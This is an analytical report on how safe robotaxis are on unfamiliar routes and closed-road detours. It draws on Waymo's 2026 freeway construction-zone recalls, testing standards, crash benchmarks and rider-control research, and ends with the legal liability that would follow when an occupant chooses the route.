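Operators address the safety of unfamiliar routes by testing types of situation. A test scenario specifies a road layout, the other road users and what they do, such as a cyclist pulling out from behind a parked van. A street the fleet has never driven may still consist of junctions, parked cars and cyclists that the system has handled in thousands of variations.

Waymo takes its scenarios from its own driving, human crash records and experts' knowledge of the operational design domain (Waymo, 2022). It compares the system with a model of a driver who is never tired or distracted, which is a higher standard than any real person meets. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the system's score rises or falls on each scenario depending on whether it avoids a collision, or makes it less severe, compared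 with the model driver. Each group of similar scenarios has its own minimum score.

An average over a group can hide a bad failure, so some mistakes should fail a system on their own. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a procedure in which breaking certain fixed rules fails the system outright. If a system breaks none of them, the procedure then assesses how likely and how severe its other failures are. Driving into a coned-off lane with workers in it could reasonably count as an outright failure.

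Most variations have to run in simulation because no company could stage them all on a track. The results are only as reliable as the simulation is realistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on how well simulation matches the road, counted 107 studies that compared sensor data or what the system perceived, and 96 that compared driving behaviour. Only 34 measured crashes or other safety outcomes, and 23 reported no measure at all. Researchers have therefore checked whether simulated objects look right to the sensors much more often than whether a car that passes a simulated test is safer on the road.

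Outside testers can find failures that a developer has missed. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. That rate can't be used to estimate how often a commercial robotaxi would crash. The tests also found unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about, and an unfamiliar route might reveal others like them.

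### What the standards do about the unforeseen

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation, for example because the software doesn't recognise an unusual road closure. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that a car in open traffic always carries some risk, even when it behaves exactly as its designers specified.

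ISO 34502, published in 2022, gives a method for building test scenarios. Developers start with factors that can cause trouble, such as glare on a sensor, a driver cutting in or a slippery surface, and combine them into critical scenarios. This can produce situations that no car has yet met. But the method is aimed at what developers can reasonably foresee, and a factor that nobody has thought of will be missing from every combination.

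UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case rather than a fixed list of tests or a pass mark. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decided that its system was safe enough to go without a human driver. Under UL 4600 the developer must also watch for events on the road that contradict the case, and revise it when they occur. This is probably the most realistic way to treat unforeseen events, but it means that passengers are exposed to them before the case is revised.

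*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that both the EU's regulation and the UN's Regulation 157 treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. Of the two, only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operational design domain.

Waymo judges each release by twelve criteria. One concerns scenarios that could cause severe injury, and Favarò and colleagues include in it the rate at which new ones are found. If continued searching finds fewer new scenarios, there are presumably fewer left to find. Another criterion covers monitoring on the road, which can lead the company to suspend service. The paper gives no passing thresholds, and all three levels of reviewers work inside the company. Outsiders can therefore learn what kind of evidence Waymo collects, but not how a particular release scored.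 Waymo (2025) acknowledges that companies have no agreed way to show that a system is ready.

### Waymo's release onto freeways

A staged release limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. Favarò and colleagues describe a process in which Waymo decides which new conditions to allow, introduces the software to the fleet gradually, caps the total miles, and divides them among cities according to how well it knows each one. For a big change, such as driving on freeways, Waymo also reviews whether staff are ready to support it.

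Waymo began driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix in January 2024, according to its *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). It then gave rides to employees and their guests for more than a year. On 12 November 2025 the company opened freeway trips to some paying riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* reported. Waymo's engineers showed reporters how the cars had dealt with flooding, skidding vehicles and animals on the road.

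Baron reported that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineer, said construction and police activity, among other things, can differ on freeways. In the same article, Koopman warned that miles driven at low speed don't necessarily predict what happens at high speed.

Waymo seems to have approved freeways as a category rather than route by route. It told FOX 11 that it had no limits on which freeway routes its cars could take (*Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). If so, Waymo treated a closure on a stretch its fleet had hardly driven as the same kind of problem as a closure on a familiar one.

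The evidence for that approval turned out to be too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May 2026. After the first six, in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Seven more cars then entered a construction zone in the Bay Area, where the closure was marked differently from those Waymo had addressed.

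By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars that could use freeways had new software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three came after another software update, on 6 November, that was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced a recall over closed lanes on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

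A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car meets a confusing freeway closure once every 5,000 miles and handles one in 100 of them incorrectly. It would then make the mistake once every 500,000 miles on average, and a 100,000-mile trial would have an 82% chance of finishing without one. A large fleet might drive 500,000 freeway miles in a few weeks, so the fault may first appear soon after public release.

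In Waymo's favour, the 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and the company took its cars off freeways nationwide. But 11 incidents without harm are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of harm would be about 24% per incident.

Before California's motor vehicle department lifts its ban, Waymo must also show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to different kinds of road situations, including construction zones and emergency vehicles, CBS News reported. Meanwhile, Waymo has returned to an earlier stage of testing on freeways, with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety.

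### One in 29,000

Waymo said in May 2026 that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have navigated construction zones about 380,000 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The 13 recorded incursions therefore amount to roughly one in 29,000, a seemingly reassuring rate.

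The ratio is misleading because all 13 incursions happened on freeways, while the 10,000 zones a day include city streets. Waymo hasn't split the figure by road type, but robotaxis do much of their driving in cities, so most of the zones were probably on city streets. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the period, which gave the cars less chance to make the mistake.

If freeways accounted for 10% of the zones and the cars drove on them normally for 20 of the 38 days, they would have met 20,000 freeway zones, and the rate would be about one in 1,500. If the share were only 1%, the rate would be about one in 150. Both shares are guesses because Waymo hasn't published the actual share, and the estimated rate depends heavily on it.

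Many construction zones also leave a lane open, so a car can pass them without recognising a closure. A better denominator would count only the closed lanes and ramps that the cars had to avoid. The 13 incursions in the numerator may not be independent. They fell on three days, with five on one day and seven on another, and because the cars share their software, several may make the same mistake at the same closure. The record may be closer to three independent failures than to 13, which leaves the true rate very uncertain.

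*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses this kind of error in general terms. A count of incidents supports a safety claim only alongside a count of the opportunities for them to occur, and the two counts must match in geography, road type and operating conditions. An occupant deciding whether to trust a detour past freeway roadworks needs the incident rate for freeway roadworks, which nobody outside Waymo can calculate.

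### What local crash figures can add

Researchers can now say more about how dangerous different places are for human drivers. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three American counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and worked out the human crash rate in each. They then weighted those rates by where Waymo's cars drive:

*benchmark = Σ(m × λ) / Σm*

Here *m* is Waymo's mileage in a cell and *λ* is the human crash rate there. Suppose a fleet drives 80% of its miles in a cell where people have 6 crashes per million miles and 20% in a cell where they have 2. The benchmark is 5.2. If human drivers split their miles evenly between the two cells, the county average is only 4. A fleet with a rate of 4.5 would look worse than people against that average, even though it does better than people driving in the same places.

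In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. Chen and colleagues, who work for Waymo, would have preferred smaller cells. But police reports can misplace crashes, and traffic counts for minor roads are patchy, so even for human drivers the data aren't detailed enough to assess single streets.

The differences between cities are larger still. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates in Waymo's main cities were 2 to 6 times the general average. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer crashes with injuries than people driving at the same places and times.

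Human crash rates are partly relevant to a detour. A street with many drunk or speeding drivers is more dangerous for a robotaxi too, however well it drives. But those rates can't show whether the car will respond correctly to the cones there, and the car's advantage over human drivers varies with the situation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that when Kusano and colleagues compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million Waymo miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. A car with a good average record can therefore still perform poorly in rare situations.

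For places where a fleet has little record, insurers have a method called credibility weighting. They estimate the risk as

*Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate in comparable places*

and let *Z* rise from 0 towards 1 as local experience grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes up the problem for robotaxis that move into new areas, with data on each small area's road network, population and past fatal crashes. On a street the fleet has hardly driven, *Z* is close to zero, so the estimate describes streets of that sort and tells an occupant next to nothing about this one.

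Even the figures for whole cities are uncertain. The paper had to estimate how Waymo's miles were spread over four cities, and raising the estimated total from 100 million to 130 million miles lowered the rate of reported crashes from 6.3 to 4.8 per million miles. Companies also don't assume that performance carries over to a new place. For example, Waymo planned to start in Tokyo with human drivers collecting data, according to a news report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

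### The detour compared with stopping

A rough calculation can show when stopping is more dangerous than taking the detour. At the assumed rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles, a 2-mile detour has an injury-crash risk of 8 in a million. If the street were five times as dangerous as average, the risk would be 40 in a million, or one in 25,000. Stopping in a live lane would be the worse choice if it led to an injury crash more than once in 25,000 stops. No published rate settles whether it does, but on a fast road it seems quite likely.

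Waymo treats stopping as a risk. Favarò and colleagues include improper stops, strandings and slow driving among the release criteria, paying particular attention to places near high-speed routes, and count how much these events are estimated to contribute to collisions. In a crash reported to NHTSA in April 2026, a Waymo parked in the left lane of a Houston road with its hazard lights on was in a collision with a pickup truck towing a trailer. Nobody reported an injury.

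Getting away from a bad position can be dangerous too. In another crash reported to NHTSA, a collision left a Waymo facing the wrong way across two freeway lanes, and it made contact again while trying to get off the freeway. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such crashes happen.

Remote staff may not be able to help in time. The journalist Andrew Hawkins told KJZZ in *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a big problem at 70 miles per hour. A car at that speed would travel over 1.4 kilometres in the 46 seconds that staff in the German experiment took on average to choose a route.

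Turning round is often the safest choice on an ordinary two-way street, because the car goes back along a road it just drove. But the car needs room to turn, and it can't turn round on a freeway or a ramp.

Flooding is the clearest case for stopping or turning back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault that could make a Waymo on a faster road slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A passenger would have been right to refuse to go on. Fox Business reported that, as an interim remedy, Waymo barred its cars from more of the conditions in which they might meet such floods. This also protects passengers who aren't watching the road.

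Leaving a freeway also carries risk. Waymo's comparison of 50 American urban areas found that human drivers' fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. At those rates, replacing 4 miles of freeway with 5 miles of streets nearly triples the risk of a fatal crash, though from a very low level. The figure is an average for human drivers on all freeways, so it doesn't establish that a robotaxi would be safer queueing beside roadworks than taking an early exit.

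Refusing an ordinary detour on mapped streets therefore probably makes little difference to safety, as long as the car has somewhere legal to wait. The case for refusing is stronger when the detour is a coned path through freeway works, because the evidence is weakest there, but the car is also least likely to have a safe place to stop. An operator that can't show its cars handle such paths should take those paths off the approved list before the trip begins.

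## Whether occupants judge a closed road better than the vehicle

Waymo's two freeway recalls of 2026 list 24 incidents in which its cars entered closed lanes or roadworks, often past signs or cones that most adults would understand at a glance. In many of them, an occupant might have judged the road better than the car did. But a right to refuse the car's route also lets occupants refuse when its route is correct, as it nearly always is, so the mistakes they would catch have to be weighed against the good detours they would turn down.

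### Ramps in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway roadworks. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had not recognised the signs. The roadworks were planned, so better data could have kept the ramps out of the route before any car reached the signs.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where roadworks were under way. Waymo said the system had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the works, or both. The cause affects whether a passenger would have judged the closure better than the car. A passenger can easily see cones that the car has missed, but if the car crossed the cones to avoid a truck, the passenger may not have seen the truck.

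Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version was meant to recognise freeway works better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in a work zone. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in work zones. Waymo also changed how it identified planned works and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered a work zone. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to the recall report, though on 30 July Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still described the return to Bay Area freeways as a few days off.

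### Two days in November

After the update, three Waymos still entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, CBS News reported. Kelety reports that a spokesman for California's motor vehicle department gave the date as 5 November. In the November recall report, as Wilkins quotes it, three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes on 9 November. Either three cars did this on each date, or one of the dates is wrong.

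On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break. During a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). Rivers reports that it also drove briefly on the shoulder. Officers steered into its path until it stayed behind them with the other traffic. They had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards.

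Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, and he recalls being confused but slowing down and staying behind the police. His is only one driver's recollection, but most passengers would probably have understood the scene on I-280 well enough to do the same. It is unclear whether the Waymo was carrying a passenger, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

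Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November, eight days after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles using the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. According to the filing, which Wilkins quotes, the defect is "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

A separate recall filed the same day concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that on 8 May a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and stopped at the line. The Straits Times reported that something then briefly hid the officer from the car, and a collision followed. A passenger would presumably have remembered the officer was there. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

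### Elliot Slade's ride

The best-known account from inside one of these cars is by Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco's Mission District. He posted about the ride on 19 May, so his car was probably one of the seven in the recall report, which doesn't mention passengers.

In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*, Slade describes lanes merging and cars "all over the place". The couple could tell something was wrong but expected the car to pull over. Instead, it accelerated down the closed lane for roughly 20 seconds, towards what they took to be trucks. Slade saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He put the speed at 70 miles per hour and said nobody was picking up. The car then left the freeway and stopped in a residential street. There, a Waymo representative came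 on the line and asked what they wanted to do next, and they got out.

Other evidence supports part of Slade's account. He filmed the car trying to merge, and Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could enter freeway work zones and drive through them at speed. Slade is the only source for the 20 seconds, the 70 miles per hour, the unanswered call and the claim that police chased the car. In posts quoted by SFist (2026), he also wrote that it "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks. In its statement to CBS News, Waymo announced a pause in freeway trips but didn't discuss his ride.

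### What a button could have changed

Slade told CBS News that the couple had felt "completely helpless", with no way into the driver's seat. He didn't say whether he had tried the pull-over button. It might not have helped much, since it relies on the car to find a safe place to stop, and the car had just misjudged which lanes were safe to drive in.

An emergency stop in the lane would have done more. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres a second, or 630 metres in 20 seconds. If a passenger takes 3.5 seconds to react, the average in the simulated trials of route suggestions described earlier, the car travels about 110 metres before braking. If it then brakes fairly firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, it travels another 160 metres. It therefore stops after about 270 metres, less than half the distance it would have covered in 20 seconds. The stop would leave two people in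 a work lane among trucks, but this is probably safer for them and the workers than driving through at 70.

A right to refuse a detour would have had to work before the car reached the cones. If the car requests consent only after it has detected a closure and planned a way round it, it would not have done so in May. Either it hadn't detected the works or it had ranked another hazard above them, and in both cases it was changing lanes to deal with traffic, not proposing a new route. Only an unprompted instruction from the passenger, such as "not down there", could have kept it out. It is doubtful that Slade would have given one, because although he was alert and worried, he assumed until the last moment that the car would do the sensible thing.

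The Phoenix ramp closures are easier for a passenger to judge. A ramp closure sign takes a second or two to read, and a car that hasn't yet turned onto the ramp can usually continue along the street. But the passenger has to be looking ahead at the time, and many riders are looking at their phones.

These cases all drew attention because the car was wrong. Hardly anyone posts a video of a detour that alarmed them and turned out fine, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a worried passenger is right.

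### What riders want from control

Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. All had used robotaxis within the previous six months, and each interview lasted about 55 minutes. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries. The interviewees were aged 19 to 29, and most had used Baidu's Apollo Go. Some had ridden only once, and one had ridden more than 100 times.

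These riders often felt more in control than in an ordinary taxi, but that control covered the temperature, the music, the windows and the colour of the light on the roof. They could do as they liked without asking a driver. They valued being able to see where the car was going, and one said that robotaxis don't deliberately take detours. On safety, some were anxious about having less control and doubted that the designers knew enough about driving on real roads, while others thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they were cautious and obeyed the law.

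Riders were also unsure what to do in an emergency, which Deng and He blame on poor instructions and support. Some participants wrongly thought that the cabin camera worked only during calls and didn't record. Some of these riders were probably also poorly informed about what the car can and can't detect at a closure.

Studies with hidden human drivers also give decent evidence, though from small groups, that passengers want to be able to intervene. Among those that Deng and He review, Meurer and colleagues observed 10 people on 33 rides, and Lim and colleagues found that their nine participants expected an easy way out of the car in an emergency. Yoo and colleagues proposed an emergency stop and a speed control to reduce anxiety. As Deng and He describe it, this research covers what people felt and expected, not what share of interventions were justified.

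### Tesla drivers on roads they didn't know

There is more evidence about when people chose to take the wheel in cars that let them. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, two Tesla systems of the time. Both systems needed a driver to watch the road. Tesla has since deployed cars that don't, so the technology in the study is outdated. The drivers came from online Tesla communities, 91% were male, and their average age was 42.

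Some drivers said they switched the system off on unfamiliar roads because they lacked experience there and didn't trust it to cope. Others took over because the car was following the wrong route, or because they expected it to fail at something they could do themselves. Some switched it off because their passengers were uncomfortable. Nordhoff and De Winter also cite earlier research in which drivers took over ahead of construction zones and emergency vehicles, situations in which Waymo's cars went wrong in 2026.

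People therefore seem to be suspicious in roughly the right situations. But a driver who takes over never finds out whether the car would have managed, and the interviews couldn't show this either. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that switching the system off can prevent a crash or lose a safety benefit. Robotaxi passengers may also refuse a street because it is new to them, even though the fleet drives it every day.

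Trust in the vehicle also changes for reasons that have little to do with the next hazard. In the simulator experiment by Sheng and colleagues, how often people took over varied with the order in which the car met the hazards. Whether a passenger refuses the car's route may similarly depend on whether the car braked hard two streets earlier.

### A little control over an algorithm

Letting people intervene might make them trust the machine more, and so intervene less. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested a similar idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Their participants predicted students' scores on a maths test and earned more for better predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

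In the first experiment, with 288 people, about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, with roughly 800 people, around 70% chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by up to 10 points or only 2, but just under half did when they couldn't change them at all. People who could adjust the model's forecasts also made better ones, largely because they were more likely to rely on the model, which was more accurate than they were.

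These results suggest that a robotaxi passenger who can refuse one street might accept the rest of the route more readily, and that a small power might satisfy people almost as well as a large one. But moving a forecast by 2 points can do very little damage, whereas refusing one street can put a car in a worse place. The participants also had time to think, which a passenger approaching a closed road may not have. And if people are about as content with 2 points as with 10, their contentment isn't evidence that a control does any good, and an operator could exploit this by giving passengers a button that changes almost nothing.

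### When remote staff get it wrong

When a car's software can't determine what to do, the alternative to asking the passenger is asking remote staff, who also make mistakes. In the school bus case cited by Senator Markey's office, staff gave the car wrong information, but anyone in the car's front seats could probably have seen the bus's stop sign. Staff answer the question the software sends them, so they can repeat an error in how it interpreted the scene. A passenger sees the scene independently, so even a fairly unreliable passenger is useful as a check.

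Slade's ride may be another case, but the evidence supports only that staff may have been involved. SFist reports that a second video he posted shows a remote operator taking over before the trouble began. However, Waymo has said that its staff advise the car and don't drive it, and its recall report doesn't list staff error among the causes.

Staff can also fail by not answering. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, gives figures for the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymos stopped for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. City emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The cause was overload rather than bad judgement, but a passenger who could see that the junction was clear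 had no way to pass that on to the car.

### A thousand needless refusals for each justified one

Nobody has published the rates at which robotaxi passengers would refuse good and bad detours. Invented figures can still show what those rates would have to be. Let *p* be the share of detours that are bad, *h* the share of bad ones that occupants refuse, and *f* the share of good ones that they refuse. Then

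*needless refusals per justified refusal = (1 − p) × f / (p × h)*

Suppose 1 detour in 10,000 is bad, and occupants refuse half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. A million detours would include 100 bad ones, of which occupants would refuse 50. They would also refuse about 50,000 of the 999,900 good ones. Needless refusals would outnumber justified ones by about 1,000 to 1, even though occupants are ten times as likely to refuse a bad detour as a good one, because so few detours are bad. The two kinds of refusal would be equal in number only if occupants wrongly refused about one good detour in 20,000.

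Whether this is acceptable depends on how much time a refusal adds. If it adds 3 minutes, occupants lose 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, for each bad detour they avoid, which is far too much to avoid being stuck for 40 minutes. If it adds 10 seconds, they lose just under 3 hours.

"Needless" here means needless for safety, since occupants may have other good reasons to refuse. Refusals can also add risks. Suppose one bad detour in 100 would injure somebody. The 50 justified refusals would then prevent half an injury per million detours. If each refusal adds a mile of driving, the 50,000 extra miles would cause 0.2 injury crashes at the rate assumed earlier of 4 per million miles, offsetting 40% of the benefit. If one refusal in 100,000 led to an injury, perhaps because some cars stopped in bad places, the whole benefit would be gone.

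The share of refusals that are needless also depends on where the detour is. If cars wrongly entered freeway roadworks as often as one time in 150, the higher of the earlier guesses, occupants would make only 15 needless refusals for each justified one.

### Asking only in doubtful cases

The car could ask occupants to approve only the detours it rates as doubtful. Suppose it rates 1% of detours this way, or 10,000 in a million, and these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. If occupants refuse good and bad detours at the same rates as before, they refuse 40 bad detours and about 500 good ones. They catch 10 fewer bad detours than if the car asked every time, but they avoid nearly all the needless refusals.

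Asking occupants only in doubtful cases depends on the car detecting when it is uncertain, and part of the problem in 2026 was that it didn't. A car that misses the cones altogether has high confidence in its route, so it doesn't prompt the occupants. If the doubtful cases included only 10 of the 100 bad detours, occupants would catch 5.

A third possibility is a control that is always available but that the car never prompts occupants to use. They would overlook more bad detours but would rarely refuse a good one for no particular reason. The last row below assumes that they refuse 30% of bad detours and 0.1% of good ones. The final column gives the delay that a bad detour must cause before refusals of 3 minutes each are worthwhile.

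| When occupants can refuse | Justified | Needless | Needless per justified | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car asks at every detour | 50 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Car asks in doubtful cases, which include 80 of the 100 bad | 40 | 500 | 12 | 37 minutes |
| Car asks in doubtful cases, which include 10 of the 100 bad | 5 | 500 | 100 | 5 hours |
| Car never asks, control always available | 30 | 1,000 | 33 | 100 minutes |

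The second row is the best, but it needs a car that is good at estimating its own uncertainty. The last row works even when the car is highly confident in a wrong judgment. An operator could use both, as long as the prompts don't frighten occupants into refusing good detours. If a warning that the car was unsure made occupants refuse 20% of the good detours without refusing any more of the bad ones, the second row would go from 12 needless refusals per justified one to about 50.

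### The passenger as a witness

The car could treat an unprompted objection as evidence that the detour is bad, without having to stop or change route straight away. With the figures in the last row, a passenger is 300 times as likely to object to a bad detour as to a good one, so one objection raises the chance that the detour is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 3%. That is enough to justify slowing down, checking again for cones and sending staff the video, but not stopping in a live lane.

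The car should probably act on a passenger's report that a road is closed but not on a report that it is open, since treating a closed road as open is worse than treating an open road as closed. In the power cut, this rule would have kept passengers from telling their cars to go through empty junctions, but staff could still consider what a passenger told them.

Reports are much stronger evidence when they agree. If passengers in two cars object to the same stretch of road, independently and at the same rates, the chance that it is closed or otherwise bad rises to about 90%. Several of the Waymos that went wrong on 19 April or 18 May may have driven into the same roadworks. If so, a report from a passenger looking out of the window of the first car could have made the cars behind slow down.

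## Who is responsible for a route the occupant chose

Suppose a robotaxi in California comes to a closed street. Its screen offers two approved routes, and the occupant taps the quicker one, a coned path beside the roadworks. The car misreads the cones and hits a worker.

The accident raises four separate legal questions: who committed a traffic offence, who must compensate the worker, whether the driving system was defective, and whether the operator keeps its permit. The occupant's tap has very little effect on the answers, though it could affect how much of the worker's compensation the operator has to pay.

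### The traffic offence

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether such cars may use public roads, described the notices in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as a way for police to cite companies for moving violations.

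California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules adopted in April 2026, requires an officer's notice of an alleged offence to go to the "manufacturer", meaning the company that holds the permit. In Waymo's case, that company is also the operator. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The officer must record the alleged offence, the time, the place and the number plate, and confirm that the system was driving. The officer does not have to record anything about the occupant or who chose the street.

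A notice is milder than an ordinary ticket. Under California Vehicle Code section 38752, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Critics complained, according to the trucking magazine Land Line, that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, expected the data to help the DMV decide when to adjust a permit. So a notice over the injured worker would probably matter most as evidence on the fourth question.

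California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles leaves a little doubt about whether the occupant is responsible. It defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody sits there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A lawyer could argue that a passenger does this by tapping "Start trip". The argument looks weak for a robotaxi, because the company decides when and where the system may drive, and the new notices go to the company. Even if the passenger counted as the operator, choosing between two lawful routes wouldn't be an offence.

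### Compensation for the worker

Even if the occupant had tapped a button accepting every risk of the coned path, that agreement would be between the occupant and the operator. It couldn't take away the right to sue from the worker, who never saw the screen or agreed to anything.

The worker could claim that the operator was negligent in offering the path or in how the car drove it. Since 1969, California has also let bystanders sue over defective products without proving that the maker was careless. To get a permit, the company must show the California DMV that it can pay court judgments for injuries, deaths and property damage its cars cause. The state's vehicle code sets the amount at $5 million.

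The worker might also try to sue the occupant. Passengers aren't normally liable for a driver's mistakes, but there are exceptions. In *Navarrete v. Meyer* (2015), a California appeal court allowed a claim against a passenger to go ahead after the car killed a man. She had told the driver to take a particular street and go fast, knowing that its dips could send the car into the air. Unlike her, an occupant who picks a route from the operator's own list has no say over the speed and has good reason to think the car can drive it safely.

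Blaming the occupant even slightly could still cost the worker money. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and other non-economic harm. Suppose the worker loses $1 million in earnings and medical costs, and a jury also awards $2 million for pain. If the jury puts 90% of the fault on the operator and 10% on the occupant, the operator owes the full $1 million but only $1.8 million for pain. The worker must collect the other $200,000 from the occupant, who may not have it. An operator therefore has a financial reason to blame the occupant, even though the occupant's consent doesn't bind the worker.

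Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from anyone else who was responsible. The occupant's choice of route would come up, if at all, only after the insurer had paid the injured person.

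Smith and Wansley note that most legal writing on automated driving has dealt with safety regulation and liability for accidents. One work they list, a 2019 article by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposes that manufacturers should eventually pay for injuries without anyone having to prove fault. Under such a scheme, there would be little point in arguing over who chose the route.

### A defect in the driving system

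If a self-driving system mistakes the workers' side of a row of traffic cones for the open lane, it has the same fault whether the route planner or the occupant chose the street. California courts generally look at the product itself, treating a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

The occupant's choice could help the manufacturer if it were an unforeseeable misuse, but tapping a route that the car displays is highly foreseeable. The menu may be a second defect, because the system shouldn't have offered a coned path if it couldn't drive one reliably. Labeling the route "rarely driven" wouldn't fix that defect.

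A recall doesn't depend on the worker's claim or on anyone having been hurt. The company must report a safety defect to NHTSA and, under California DMV rules, send the state a copy the same day. The DMV can also suspend the affected cars immediately if the driving system has an open recall. Waymo's November recall over closed lanes, which had no finished remedy when the company announced it, looks like one of these.

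### The permit, and roads that nobody may choose

The DMV can restrict a permit without taking it away. It can limit the number of cars or the hours, areas, types of road or weather in which they drive, or it can require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

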